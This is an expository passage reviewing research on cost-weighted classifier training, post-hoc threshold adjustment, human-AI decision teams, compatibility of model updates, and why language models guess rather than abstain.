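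The alternative is to train with ordinary cross-entropy and apply the same formula to the finished network's probabilities. The developer can then change the error weights without retraining. For a hospital with a ratio of 6.7 to 1, the same 5% becomes 0.26 and the top answer is "healthy". The adjustment depends on good calibration, especially for small probabilities. With the original error weights, if the network outputs 0.1% for a patient whose true probability is 5%, the adjusted figure is 0.09 instead of 0.84.

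In theory, it doesn't matter which method the developer uses, because the formula never changes how patients rank by risk. *Weighting-Based Strategies for Classification* (Sakho, Malherbe and Scornet, 2026) concludes that with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, weighted and unweighted training perform identically once the threshold is shifted. Any difference between the two in practice must therefore come from what a real network fails to learn.

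### Seven comparisons

Many developers expect weighted training to do better in practice. They assume that training on the user's objective gives better results by that objective, because the objective then influences what the model learns. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) call this assumption the aligned learning premise in *Misaligned by Design*, where they tested it and found that it failed.

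For the X-ray tests, the researchers took a public collection of 112,120 images with computer-generated disease labels and kept the 91,324 that had a single label, which could be "no finding". They trained a 121-layer network to choose among all the labels. One version used a loss that gave pneumonia 99 times the weight of any other label. The other used ordinary cross-entropy, and the researchers applied the formula to its predictions afterwards. They trained each version five times, with 40 passes through the data each time.

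They scored both versions on test images using the weighted loss, which only the first had been trained to minimise. They also measured classification utility, which weights each correct answer by its class, so correctly identifying pneumonia counts 99 times as much as correctly classifying an image without it.

The researchers repeated the comparison with three other conditions in place of pneumonia, and with weights that made up for the rarity of each label. They also ran it on the CIFAR photographs with a vision transformer, a different type of network, giving the large weight to the hardest class. The table shows averages over five runs, each at its best point in training.

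| Class with the large weight | Weighted loss, weighted training | Weighted loss, later adjustment | Utility, weighted training | Utility, later adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration (dense areas in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
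| All X-ray labels, by rarity | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Later adjustment gave a lower weighted loss in all seven comparisons. For pneumonia the loss was 7% lower, and the worst of the five adjusted runs (0.755) was better than the best of the five weighted runs (0.796). The adjusted network also had a lower loss after every pass through the data, so the result does not depend on when training stops.

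Two of the X-ray results are much weaker. For infiltration, the loss was only 1.4% lower, the runs overlapped and the utility was the same. For cardiomegaly, the loss was consistently lower, by 4.5%, but the average utility was again the same, and the best single run was a weighted one. In either case, a hospital that used only the answers would have gained nothing from later adjustment.

Even the 6% gain in utility for pneumonia depends on few patients. Only 0.3% of the training images showed pneumonia, and if the share was the same in the test set, about 55 of its roughly 18,000 images did. Autor and colleagues note that utility depends heavily on single images of a rare class. They also picked each run's best point by looking at the test results, which a hospital could not do.

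The adjustment is essential. Without it, the unweighted network did worse than the weighted one on both measures for pneumonia, so a developer who only removed the weights would have made the classifier less useful.

### Choosing and learning

Autor and colleagues explain the results by separating two tasks that a loss controls: learning to tell patients apart, and choosing what to output once the network has estimated how likely each disease is.

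The same distinction applies to radiologists. Lowering the threshold for diagnosing pneumonia reduces missed cases but raises more false alarms, while reading X-rays more skilfully can reduce both. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu found that radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases, which would not happen if radiologists differed only in their thresholds. The researchers attribute 39% of the variation in diagnoses and 78% of the variation in missed cases to skill.

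Class weights lead to the correct decision by turning a 5% risk into an output of 0.84. The problem is with learning, because training follows the slope of the loss and so does little to teach a network a distinction that barely lowers it.

Suppose a network gives a group of patients a 50% probability of pneumonia, and could learn to split them into two equal halves with probabilities of 30% and 70%. With ordinary cross-entropy, the split lowers the group's mean loss from 0.693 to 0.611. If pneumonia cases are instead weighted 99 to 1 against the others, with the weights scaled to average 1 (1.98 and 0.02), the best output is 0.990 for the whole group, and 0.977 and 0.996 for the two halves. The outputs hardly change, and the split lowers the mean loss only from 0.056 to 0.053, a reduction about 25 times smaller than with ordinary cross-entropy.

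Multiplying both weights by 25 would restore the reward for this group but would also make the loss much steeper elsewhere. Developers would normally have to compensate with smaller training steps, so Autor and colleagues do not consider this a solution.

The reduction varies by patient. With these weights, the reward for a small distinction is about a third of its ordinary size around a probability of 5%, unchanged at 1%, and nearly doubled for patients at almost no risk. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that the weighted reward is higher at extreme probabilities, so they say weighted training might work best where the early stages of learning are very easy.

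This complicates their explanation. A doctor who accepts the ratio of 99 to 1 would treat patients at 30% and at 70% alike, so a network that can't distinguish them does this doctor no direct harm. The distinctions that matter are around 1%, where the weights do not reduce the reward. The explanation works only if a network that becomes worse at distinguishing 30% from 70% also becomes worse at distinguishing probabilities around 1%, perhaps because both depend on the same features of the image. That is plausible, but the experiments do not test it.

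Noise in training could also explain part of the result. The X-ray network was trained on 16 images at a time, so only about one step in 20 included a pneumonia image, which then outweighed the other 15 combined. Statisticians have long known that unnecessary weights can make estimates less precise. Autor and colleagues reject this explanation because it implies that the unweighted network should win even without adjustment, and that network lost. But without adjustment, the unweighted network estimates the true probability, while the weighted loss rewards a much higher output, so the network would have scored badly however precise its estimates were.

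The number of classes may matter too. In earlier work, Caplin, Martin and Marx trained networks only to separate pneumonia from everything else. The effect was in the same direction and statistically significant, but too small to matter much in practice.

### Cases where weighting helps

Other experiments do not show that weighted training is generally worse. In *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, Kang and Mussmann (2026) gave every example its own cost. For online comments and for pictures of turkeys that might be injured, the cost was higher when the example's labellers agreed. For blood pressure, the cost was the distance from the threshold for hypertension. For plants, the cost came from a language model's confidence that the plant was wild or cultivated.

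They measured the share of the total cost that fell on wrongly classified examples, averaged over ten runs. The last column shows the results for a method that trained without costs and used them when choosing the answer.

| Task | Ordinary training | Cost-weighted training | Costs applied afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 1.76% | 1.79% | 1.77% |
| Injured turkeys | 4.16% | 3.55% | 3.67% |
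| High blood pressure | 14.83% | 14.46% | 15.29% |
| Wild plants | 10.39% | 11.08% | 10.38% |

Weighting helped on two tasks and hurt on two, and most of the differences were within the margin of error. It did help on artificial data where the input almost completely determined the cost, lowering the share from 0.50% to 0.40%. Kang and Mussmann suggest weights are useful to the extent that a model can predict the cost from the input. They also cite earlier evidence that weights gradually lose their effect in networks that can fit all their training data.

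The turkey and plant results come from training only a final layer on top of a fixed network. When Kang and Mussmann trained the whole network on the plants, weighting lowered the share from 9.34% to 8.77%, so the same weighting can help one model and harm another on the same task.

Sakho and colleagues found something similar for small decision trees. In the simplest setting, where risk rises in a straight line with one measurement, weighted and unweighted trees offer the same trade-off between precision and recall. But weighting did better in some artificial examples with an isolated peak of high risk, when the trees were too small to represent the whole pattern. Weighting can stop a model this limited from leaving out the rare class.

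*Thumb on the Scale* (2025) compares weighted and unweighted training by the error on whichever class the model handles worse. Weighted training gives a lower error when the classes are only mildly separated, but a higher one when they are far apart. The unweighted model keeps its threshold from training, so the result does not show that weighting beats adjusting the threshold afterward.

### When to keep preferences out of training

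Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, looks for conditions under which later adjustment is at least as good for every user, whatever their error costs. He considers two-outcome events, such as pneumonia or no pneumonia. In his model, a more informative classifier spreads its probabilities more widely around the average while remaining calibrated. More information lowers the expected loss but requires more data, computing power or model capacity. Training stops when the reduction in loss no longer justifies the extra resources.

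The main condition is that putting preferences into the loss must reduce the benefit of extra information. Gans also assumes that the classifiers can be ranked from less to more informative, which is not true of every pair. If both conditions hold, training without preferences gives the more informative classifier, and anyone who uses its probabilities optimally does at least as well as they would with the other classifier.

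Suppose a clinic has 100 patients, ten of whom have pneumonia, and a missed case is as bad as 6.7 false alarms. The clinic should then treat anyone whose risk is above 13%. A classifier trained without weights puts half the patients at 2% and half at 18%. The clinic treats the second half, which leads to 41 false alarms and one missed case, together as bad as 47.7 false alarms. A weighted classifier might learn less about who has pneumonia, and no later adjustment can recover that information. After conversion back to true probabilities, it might put half the patients at 8% and half at 12%. Neither group reaches 13%, so the clinic treats nobody and misses all ten cases, which is as bad as 67 false alarms.

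But the main condition often fails. For weighted cross-entropy, Gans proves that it holds only if neither weight is above 1. Weights of 1.98 and 0.02 fail it because they increase the reward for learning below 1%. Dividing both by 1.98 would satisfy the condition, but would also shrink the whole loss relative to weight decay and other restraints on training. In the CIFAR experiments, the weights averaged 1 across the classes, so the large one had to be above 1. Gans's theorem, which also covers only two outcomes, therefore does not guarantee the results that Autor and colleagues found.

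Gans suggests testing the explanation on real networks by calibrating the weighted and unweighted models and comparing how widely their probabilities are spread. If weighted training makes a network learn less, its calibrated probabilities should be closer to the average.

### When people do not apply the best rule

Later adjustment also works only if somebody applies it correctly. Gans points to a 2023 study in which many radiologists overrode confident AI predictions with their own less accurate judgements, even though they knew the predictions were well calibrated. He attributes such behaviour to the effort of working with probabilities, and assumes this effort grows with the amount of information in them.

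A less informative tool can then be the better one. Suppose an unweighted classifier could save a clinic the equivalent of 19 false alarms per 100 patients, and a weighted classifier could save 15. If the effort of using them is equivalent to 10 and 4 false alarms, the net savings are 9 and 11, so the weighted classifier is better. If the staff are busier and the effort counts double, they will ignore the unweighted classifier, because the effort of using it (20) would exceed the savings (19). The weighted one would still save a net 7. In general, building preferences into training is better when the effort it saves outweighs the information it loses.

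This argument depends on staff having to use each tool as supplied. A developer could instead train without weights, apply the hospital's costs automatically and show the doctor only a recommendation or a few risk levels. Gans notes that this can often save the same effort without making the classifier learn less. Confusing probabilities are therefore not a sufficient reason for weighted training when the display can be changed.

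### Errors that people find inexplicable

Costs can also reflect how strange an error seems. Olmo, Sengupta and Kambhampati (2020), in *Not all Failure Modes are Created Equal*, argue that calling a dog an airplane damages users' trust more than calling it a cat, although ordinary cross-entropy has no term for this difference. They propose a loss with a weight for every pair of classes, which is larger when people find the confusion reasonable. If the correct class is i, the loss is

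−(W_i1 × ln p₁ + … + W_in × ln p_n).

For a picture of a dog, the weights might be 0.80 for dog, 0.15 for cat and 0.05 for airplane. The loss is then lowest when the network outputs these numbers, so even a network that recognised every dog would output only 0.80 for dog, and users could not read its outputs as ordinary probabilities.

Olmo and colleagues tried three sources for the weights on CIFAR-10, where ordinary training gave 91.85% accuracy. Weights from 511,400 human labels of individual images reduced accuracy to 83.61%. Weights from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, needed no new labels and gave 86.03%. The best of the three, at 91.17%, came from asking 50 people how reasonable it would be to confuse each pair of classes.

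On ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, the WordNet weights lowered accuracy from 79.68% to 78.74%. People rated the resulting errors as more reasonable, at 2.90 compared with 1.46 on a scale from 0 to 4. But they rated only 50 images, which the researchers drew from the more serious errors, so typical errors may have improved less.

A developer could also take strangeness into account after training. Suppose an ordinary network assigns a picture probabilities of 0.40 for airplane, 0.35 for dog and 0.25 for cat. If a right answer is worth 1, a confusion between dog and cat is worth 0.5 and any other error is worth 0, the expected values are 0.40 for "airplane", 0.475 for "dog" and 0.425 for "cat", so "dog" is the best answer even though "airplane" has the highest probability. Olmo and colleagues did not include this method in their comparison.

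An error that seems reasonable is not always less harmful. Olmo and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that meets a kangaroo. If the car mistook the kangaroo for a boy, the error may seem bizarre, but the car would still stop. It might not stop if it mistook the kangaroo for a bottle.

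## Advice from a classifier that people must decide whether to trust

Doctors, judges and loan officers usually treat a classifier's answer as advice. In each case, they can accept the answer or do the work themselves. The advice saves them effort only when they can safely skip that work, and neither accuracy nor mean cross-entropy measures how often they can.

### The value of an answer that nobody has to check

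Imagine a loan officer who gains 1 from a right decision and loses β from a wrong one. Working through an application costs the officer λ in time and leads to the right decision with probability a. If a calibrated classifier has a confidence of c, the expected values are

accepting the answer: c − β(1 − c) = (1 + β)c − β

doing the work: (1 + β)a − β − λ

so accepting is at least as good when

c ≥ a − λ/(1 + β).

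This rule comes from *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020). For an officer who never makes mistakes (a = 1), with λ = 0.5 and β = 4, the threshold is 0.9. Accepting an answer at 0.96 is worth 0.8, compared with 0.5 for doing the work.

Two calibrated classifiers give advice on 100 applications:

| | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.88 on all 100 | 0.96 on 50, 0.74 on 50 |
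| Right answers | 88 | 48 + 37 = 85 |
| Mean cross-entropy | 0.367 | 0.371 |
| Answers the officer accepts | 0 | 50 |
| Total value to the officer | 100 × 0.5 = 50 | (48 − 2 × 4) + 50 × 0.5 = 65 |

D is more accurate and has the lower mean cross-entropy, but the officer never accepts its advice and would do just as well without it. Most of E's errors fall on applications that the officer works through anyway. Temperature scaling reversed the ranking of Models A and B, but it cannot help here because D and E are already calibrated.

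### Training a classifier for the pair

Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers to directly maximise the score that a person and classifier achieve together. They used two artificial datasets and four real ones: two on credit risk, one on whether convicted people would reoffend and one on deaths in hospital. A correct decision added 1 to the score, an error subtracted 1, and doing the work themselves subtracted 0.5. The person was always right, so they would score 0.5 per case working alone, and the threshold for trusting the classifier was 0.75.

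For each classifier, they reported the expected value, which they calculated from the model's probabilities and used as the training objective, and the average number of points the pair would actually score. Each cell below gives a linear model's result after ordinary log-loss training, then after team training, with both averaged over 50 splits of the data.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Expected value | Points scored |
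|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital deaths | 0.881 → 0.877 | 0.694 → 0.760 | 0.800 → 0.765 |
| Credit risk (FICO) | 0.729 → 0.482 | 0.487 → 0.500 | 0.575 → 0.500 |
| Credit risk (German) | 0.754 → 0.739 | 0.529 → 0.529 | 0.594 → 0.575 |
| Reoffending | 0.669 → 0.499 | 0.485 → 0.500 | 0.520 → 0.500 |
| Artificial: two moons | 0.885 → 0.865 | 0.687 → 0.766 | 0.790 → 0.784 |
| Artificial: built for the purpose | 0.858 → 0.693 | 0.524 → 0.626 | 0.593 → 0.654 |

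The expected value rose on five of the six datasets, but the points scored rose on only one, a dataset the researchers had designed to show the effect. With a small neural network, the points also fell on all four real datasets.

Much of this mismatch comes from the objective. It credits an accepted answer with (1 + β)p − β, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Suppose the person accepts 100 answers at a calibrated confidence of 0.8. They score 80 − 20 = 60 points, but the formula gives 80 × 0.6 − 20 × 0.6 = 36, less than the 50 they would get by doing all the work themselves. The figure rises to 60 if the model's confidence is raised to 1, or to 50 if its confidence is lowered until the person accepts nothing. The expected value is not a proper scoring rule, although Bansal and colleagues present it as a measure that rewards calibrated confidence.

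On the FICO data, the classifier ended up with low confidence on every case, so the person had to decide them all. Advice still seems useful there, because a person who followed the ordinary classifier's confident advice would have scored 0.575 points per case instead of 0.5. Bansal and colleagues instead took the low confidence as a sign that advice may be of no use on this data.

They also reduced each dataset to two features so they could search exhaustively for the linear classifier with the most points. The gains over log loss were 0.068 and 0.034 on the artificial datasets, but only 0.007 for reoffending and 0.005 for hospital deaths. On the credit data, the chosen classifiers did slightly worse on new cases. A less accurate model can therefore serve the pair better, as Model E does, but on these real datasets the gain was small at best.

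### Updates that break learned trust

People also learn from experience where a model is reliable, whatever confidence it reports. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who uses a classifier to predict which patients will soon be back in hospital. It is right 95% of the time, and after a year the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is right 98% of the time but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor does not know this and keeps accepting its advice.

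To measure the effect, Bansal and colleagues hired online workers to play a game in which an assistant called Marvin labelled objects as defective or not. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct label, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing for working out the answer themselves. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a worker who always accepted would earn nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares.

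Halfway through the 150 objects, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some workers, the errors were now limited to part of the old pattern, such as small blue squares, and earnings rose. For others, Marvin began to mislabel objects that it had labelled correctly before. These workers earned less than workers who received no update, although their results stabilised once they had learned the new pattern. The game's labels were random, so workers had no expertise to rely on. A doctor who can judge the patient directly may notice a bad update sooner.

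Researchers measure such damage in several ways. The compatibility score of Bansal and colleagues is the share of the old model's right answers that the new model also gets right. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of all examples that the old model gets right and the new model gets wrong. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) adds the negative flip impact, the share of the new model's errors that the old model did not make.

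In the hospital example, suppose the new version makes two errors on 100 patients, both on elderly patients whom the old version classified correctly. The compatibility score is 93/95, or about 0.98, the negative flip rate is 2% and the negative flip impact is 100%. If ten of the patients are elderly and the old version got all ten right, accuracy for elderly patients has dropped from 100% to 80%. None of the three measures shows that both errors were in the group for which the doctor had stopped checking the classifier's advice.

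### Training against negative flips

An update's gain in accuracy equals its positive flips (wrong to right) minus its negative flips (right to wrong), so a small gain can hide many changed answers. Yan and colleagues compared two 152-layer networks that differed only in their random starting parameters. Both were right on 78.3% of ImageNet photographs, but they differed on 10.4% of them. Replacing one with the other would therefore turn about 5.2% of the answers from right to wrong and leave accuracy unchanged. *ELODI* (2022) notes that negative flips typically include mistakes made with high confidence.

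The simplest remedy is to give extra weight during training to the examples that the old model got right. Bansal and colleagues found that this worked better than imitating the old model in their tests with logistic regression. Yan and colleagues tested it on 18-layer networks, where it reduced the flip rate on ImageNet only from 6.44% to 5.72% and raised the rate on a collection of wildlife photographs from 7.77% to 11.07%.

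Yan and colleagues had more success with focal distillation, which penalises differences between the raw scores of the old and new networks. The penalty applies to every training example but is six times as heavy on those the old network got right. It cut the flip rate on ImageNet to 2.35%, while the error rate rose from 30.29% to 30.47%. In this test the new network had the same design and training data as the old one, so keeping the old one would have been better still. Focal distillation helped less when the update doubled the number of classes from 500 to 1,000, reducing the flip rate from 8.05% to about 7%.

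A classifier that learns new classes can mistake pictures of the old classes for them. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) add a constant to the raw scores of the new classes during training and remove it afterwards. The old classes get no such boost, so the network learns to separate them by a wider margin. To limit the loss of accuracy on the new classes, it also learns from the old network and an ordinary network trained on all the classes. On CIFAR-100, one version of the method cut the flip rate from 14.04% to 9.26%. The overall error rate barely changed, from 39.12% to 38.55%, but the error rate on the old classes fell from 40.40% to 34.32%, which implies more errors on the new ones.

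### Updates to language models

Users of language models often have no say in when an update happens. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, adapted Llama 1 and Llama 2 to a multiple-choice test of everyday understanding. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 72.74% and 72.91%, but 10.27% of the answers flipped from right to wrong. The researchers then trained a compatibility adapter, a small set of added parameters that draws on both versions. It cut these flips to 6.10% and raised accuracy to 79.53%, so part of the reduction came from making fewer errors overall. The adapter did not help when the old model was very weak. When the old model solved only 3.4% of a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell by three percentage points and the flip rate hardly changed.

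Users like many things about a model that they never mention in their instructions. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 on requirements that the prompt either stated or left out. Performance got worse in 22.9% of cases, and large drops were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. The August version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce skimmable text.

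Newer models still get some judgements wrong that their predecessors got right. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) gave successive models the same prompt to grade how well a passage answers a search query, then compared the grades with those of human assessors. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with the assessors more often than version 3.1 did, but 5.7% of the judgements changed from right to wrong. In the update from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, only 2.3% did.

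When GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini, 28.0% of all judgements went from right to wrong. Yu and colleagues describe this figure as a share of the older model's correct judgements, but that cannot be right, because losing 28% of those would have lowered accuracy by at most 17 percentage points, and accuracy fell by more than 20. The newer model therefore got wrong nearly half of the judgements the older one had got right. With a prompt that split the grading into several questions, the figure was 11.5%, so the loss depends heavily on how people use the model.

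Ideally, a system would detect a likely flip and send the request back to the old model. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for warning signs in updates of small open models. On a large multiple-choice test, low confidence from the new model predicted flips well among questions the old model had answered correctly, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.85. But users do not know which questions those are, and across all questions the AUC was only 0.59 to 0.63, little better than the 0.5 expected by chance.

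Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests to the old model. This repairs some flips but loses some of the new model's right answers. Only one of the three cases they describe showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points, or about three of 164 programming problems.

### When calibrated confidence misleads

Even a model that never changes and states accurate probabilities can be hard to use well. A doctor who receives a probability from a classifier also has their own opinion, often based on information the classifier lacks. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, assume that a rational person follows a monotone rule, which means that if both the classifier and the person become more confident that a patient is ill, the person never becomes less willing to treat. They prove that in some situations every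 monotone rule is worse than the best possible rule, even though the classifier is perfectly calibrated.

The following table shows how this can happen with 40 patients, ten in each cell.

| | Classifier says 40% | Classifier says 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor thinks illness less likely | 1 of 10 ill | 8 of 10 ill |
| Doctor thinks illness more likely | 7 of 10 ill | 4 of 10 ill |

The classifier is calibrated, since 8 of the 20 patients in the first column are ill and 12 of the 20 in the second. The doctor's opinion is also informative, with 9 ill patients in the first row and 11 in the second. But when the classifier and the doctor both rate illness as more likely, only 4 of 10 patients are ill, perhaps because an old scar on the X-ray misled them both.

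If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the best rule treats the two groups with 7 and 8 ill patients and makes 30 right decisions. A monotone rule that treats either of these groups must also treat the patients about whom both are most confident, but the best rule leaves them untreated. The best monotone rule treats everyone except the first group and makes 28 right decisions.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose calibrating the classifier separately for each level of the person's own confidence. In the example, the classifier would take the doctor's opinion as an input and report 10%, 80%, 70% or 40%. The doctor could treat everyone above 50% and make all 30 right decisions. More generally, they prove that a monotone rule can come close to the best one if the chance of illness never falls much as the person's confidence and the classifier's both rise, a property they call human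 alignment.

The theorem shows that the problem can occur, but not how often it does. It also assumes that people follow monotone rules, although a doctor with enough feedback might learn the exception in the table. Data from four tasks, in which people judged paintings, sarcasm, incomes and photographs of cities, give this assumption some support. People's confidence rose with the classifier's, whatever they had thought before. People with advice outperformed the classifier alone only on the city photographs, where alignment was best. But the tasks differed in many other ways, so alignment may not be the reason.

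### A card game with a calibrated adviser

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) later ran a more direct test in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*. They recruited 703 people, 302 of them only to provide data for recalibration. In each of 24 rounds, a participant saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black cards and guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile. The participant then saw the AI's estimate of the probability that the card was red and could change the guess.

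The AI was perfectly calibrated by design. Each percentage it gave applied equally often to piles with more red cards than stated and piles with fewer. To make alignment poor in one group, the game showed too many black cards from the redder piles and too many red cards from the blacker ones. The largest alignment error was 0.20 in this group, compared with 0.06 and 0.10 in two better-aligned groups.

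Alignment mattered most when a participant's first guess was not the best one. In those cases, participants in the better-aligned groups switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often. But these groups also saw different cards, so the AI's advice was not the only difference between groups.

A fourth group allows a cleaner comparison because its participants saw the same kinds of cards as the poorly aligned group, but the researchers had recalibrated the AI's probabilities for each level of a participant's confidence. The largest alignment error fell to 0.12, and participants ended with the best guess about 2 percentage points more often. The evidence for this improvement was strong when the participant's first guess had been right and weak when it had been wrong.

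The theory also explains little of the 15-point difference. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez calculated how well participants could have done with the best monotone rule, and the result was nearly the same across groups. Poor alignment may have made a good rule harder to discover, or made people less willing to change their minds.

### Old mistakes that compatibility preserves

A model that fits its current users' habits may also keep the mistakes they have adapted to. Echterhoff and colleagues argue that if a new model can't give the right answer, it should at least repeat the old model's wrong one, because users may have learned to work around it. They also warn that their adapter could carry over biases from the old model, but they did not test for this.

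In principle, a penalty on negative flips protects only the old network's right answers, but the successful methods also train the new network to imitate the old one's errors. When Yan and colleagues applied the distillation penalty only where the old network was right, the flip rate was still 5.25%. It fell to 2.35% only when they trained the new network to imitate the old one on every example.

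Their results for an upgrade from an 18-layer to a 50-layer network show the cost:

| | Ordinary training | Focal distillation |
|---|---|---|
| New errors (negative flips) | 4.89% | 2.92% |
| Errors on images the old network also got wrong | 20.96% | 23.61% |
| All errors | 25.85% | 26.53% |

Focal distillation avoids about 20 new errors per 1,000 images but leaves 26 or 27 old ones uncorrected. This is worthwhile only if a new error does at least 1.35 times as much harm as an old one. That may be true for a doctor who has stopped checking a group of patients, but it is not true for a new colleague who has never used the old version. It also becomes less likely as existing users learn how the update behaves.

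Fitting the model to each person reduces some of the conflict between users. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the penalty for new errors to the individual and reports a better trade-off between compatibility and accuracy. The improvement was 60.5% for one user but 3.9% for another. A personalized penalty can also preserve misplaced trust, because a person who relies on the model in the wrong cases gets an update that fits this habit.

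Developers could instead explain to users what has changed. Bansal and colleagues think such explanations would usefully supplement compatible training but doubt that they can replace it. Busy experts may not have time to retrain after every update, and the changes may be too complicated to summarise in terms people understand.

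## Language models that guess when users would rather hear "I don't know"

When a user asks a factual question, a language model can give an answer or reply that it doesn't know. Researchers call the second option abstention, and they call answering only when the chance of being right is high enough selective prediction. The usual test score, accuracy, gives a model nothing for abstaining. Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions:

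| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 40 | 38 |
| Wrong | 60 | 2 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 60 |
| Accuracy | 40% | 38% |
| Score if an error costs 3 points | 40 − 180 = −140 | 38 − 6 = 32 |

X has higher accuracy because it gives two more right answers than Y, but it also gives 58 more wrong ones. If a right answer earns one point, the models tie when a wrong answer loses 2/58 of a point, or about 0.03. Anyone who would subtract more than that for an error should prefer Y.

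### When a guess pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If the chance of being right is q, answering has an expected score of q − L(1 − q), which is above 0 when q is greater than the threshold t = L/(1 + L). Equivalently, L = t/(1 − t), so penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points correspond to thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. Accuracy has no penalty for wrong answers, so its threshold is 0 and any guess with some chance of being right raises the expected score.

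Real models can be ranked in the same misleading way as X and Y. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave two OpenAI models SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. When the prompt told both models always to guess, GPT-5-mini got more right than o4-mini, 21.8% compared with 20.2%. Guessing raised GPT-5-mini's share of right answers by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong ones by 55.9. Only roughly one in eleven of the extra guesses was right, so most users would have been better off without them.

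### Why pretraining leads to errors

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text by minimising mean cross-entropy over a huge collection of documents. In post-training, developers adjust it to give useful answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives two explanations, one for each stage, of why models hallucinate (produce plausible falsehoods).

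For pretraining, they compare writing text with the simpler task of deciding whether a text is valid. They imagine a finite set of plausible texts, of which V are valid and E are errors. The classification test draws half its texts from the training distribution, which they assume to be free of errors, and picks the other half at random from the E errors. Any language model can take this test if one counts a text as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/E. Kalai and colleagues prove that

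error rate of generated text ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ.

Here δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the texts above the threshold and the total the training distribution gives them.

The proof treats the two kinds of misclassification separately. An error that passes as valid adds 1/(2E) to the misclassification rate, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/E, more than twice as much. A valid text below the threshold has too little probability, but if δ is small, the model still gives about the right total probability to everything below the threshold. The valid texts there can account for at most V/E of that total, so the rest must go to errors.

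For example, suppose the training data do not include a person's birthday, and the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. One date is valid and 364 are errors. Every probability is below 1/364, so the classifier rejects all the dates. Its only mistake is rejecting the true birthday, which makes up half the test, so its misclassification rate is 50%. With δ equal to 0, the lower bound on the model's error rate is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model names a wrong date 99.7% of the time.

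Minimising cross-entropy favours this model. If a new document states the birthday, the model's loss on the date is ln 365 = 5.90, and no other way of dividing the probability does better on average. A model that gave 99% of the probability to "I don't know" and divided the rest evenly among the dates would have a loss of 10.5. More generally, Kalai and colleagues show that δ is the absolute rate at which the mean cross-entropy changes as the above-threshold probabilities are scaled up or down together. If δ were not 0, a small rescaling would lower the loss, so training tends to make δ small.

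The model is therefore calibrated in the sense that it generates each date as often as that date is right. This differs from the calibration of a classifier's confidence. A model that always said "I don't know" about unfamiliar birthdays would have a large δ, but it could still report accurate probabilities if asked.

The researchers also estimate that, for arbitrary facts with no pattern, the error rate should be at least about the share of training facts that appear only once. This builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating the probability that the next item will be new from the share of items seen once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound subtracts some correction terms, including (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples. With δ at 0, the guaranteed minimum error rate in the birthday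 example is only about 8% for a million training examples and 18% for 100 million.

Some errors have causes other than a fact appearing only once. Models often invent book and article references, although most publications appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store titles. They also found that DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counted them correctly.

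### What the theorem leaves open

Some researchers have concluded that hallucination is inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match a computable "ground truth" function on every input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and say "I don't know" to everything else. Their own lower bound applies to pretrained models with a small δ, and post-training can increase δ.

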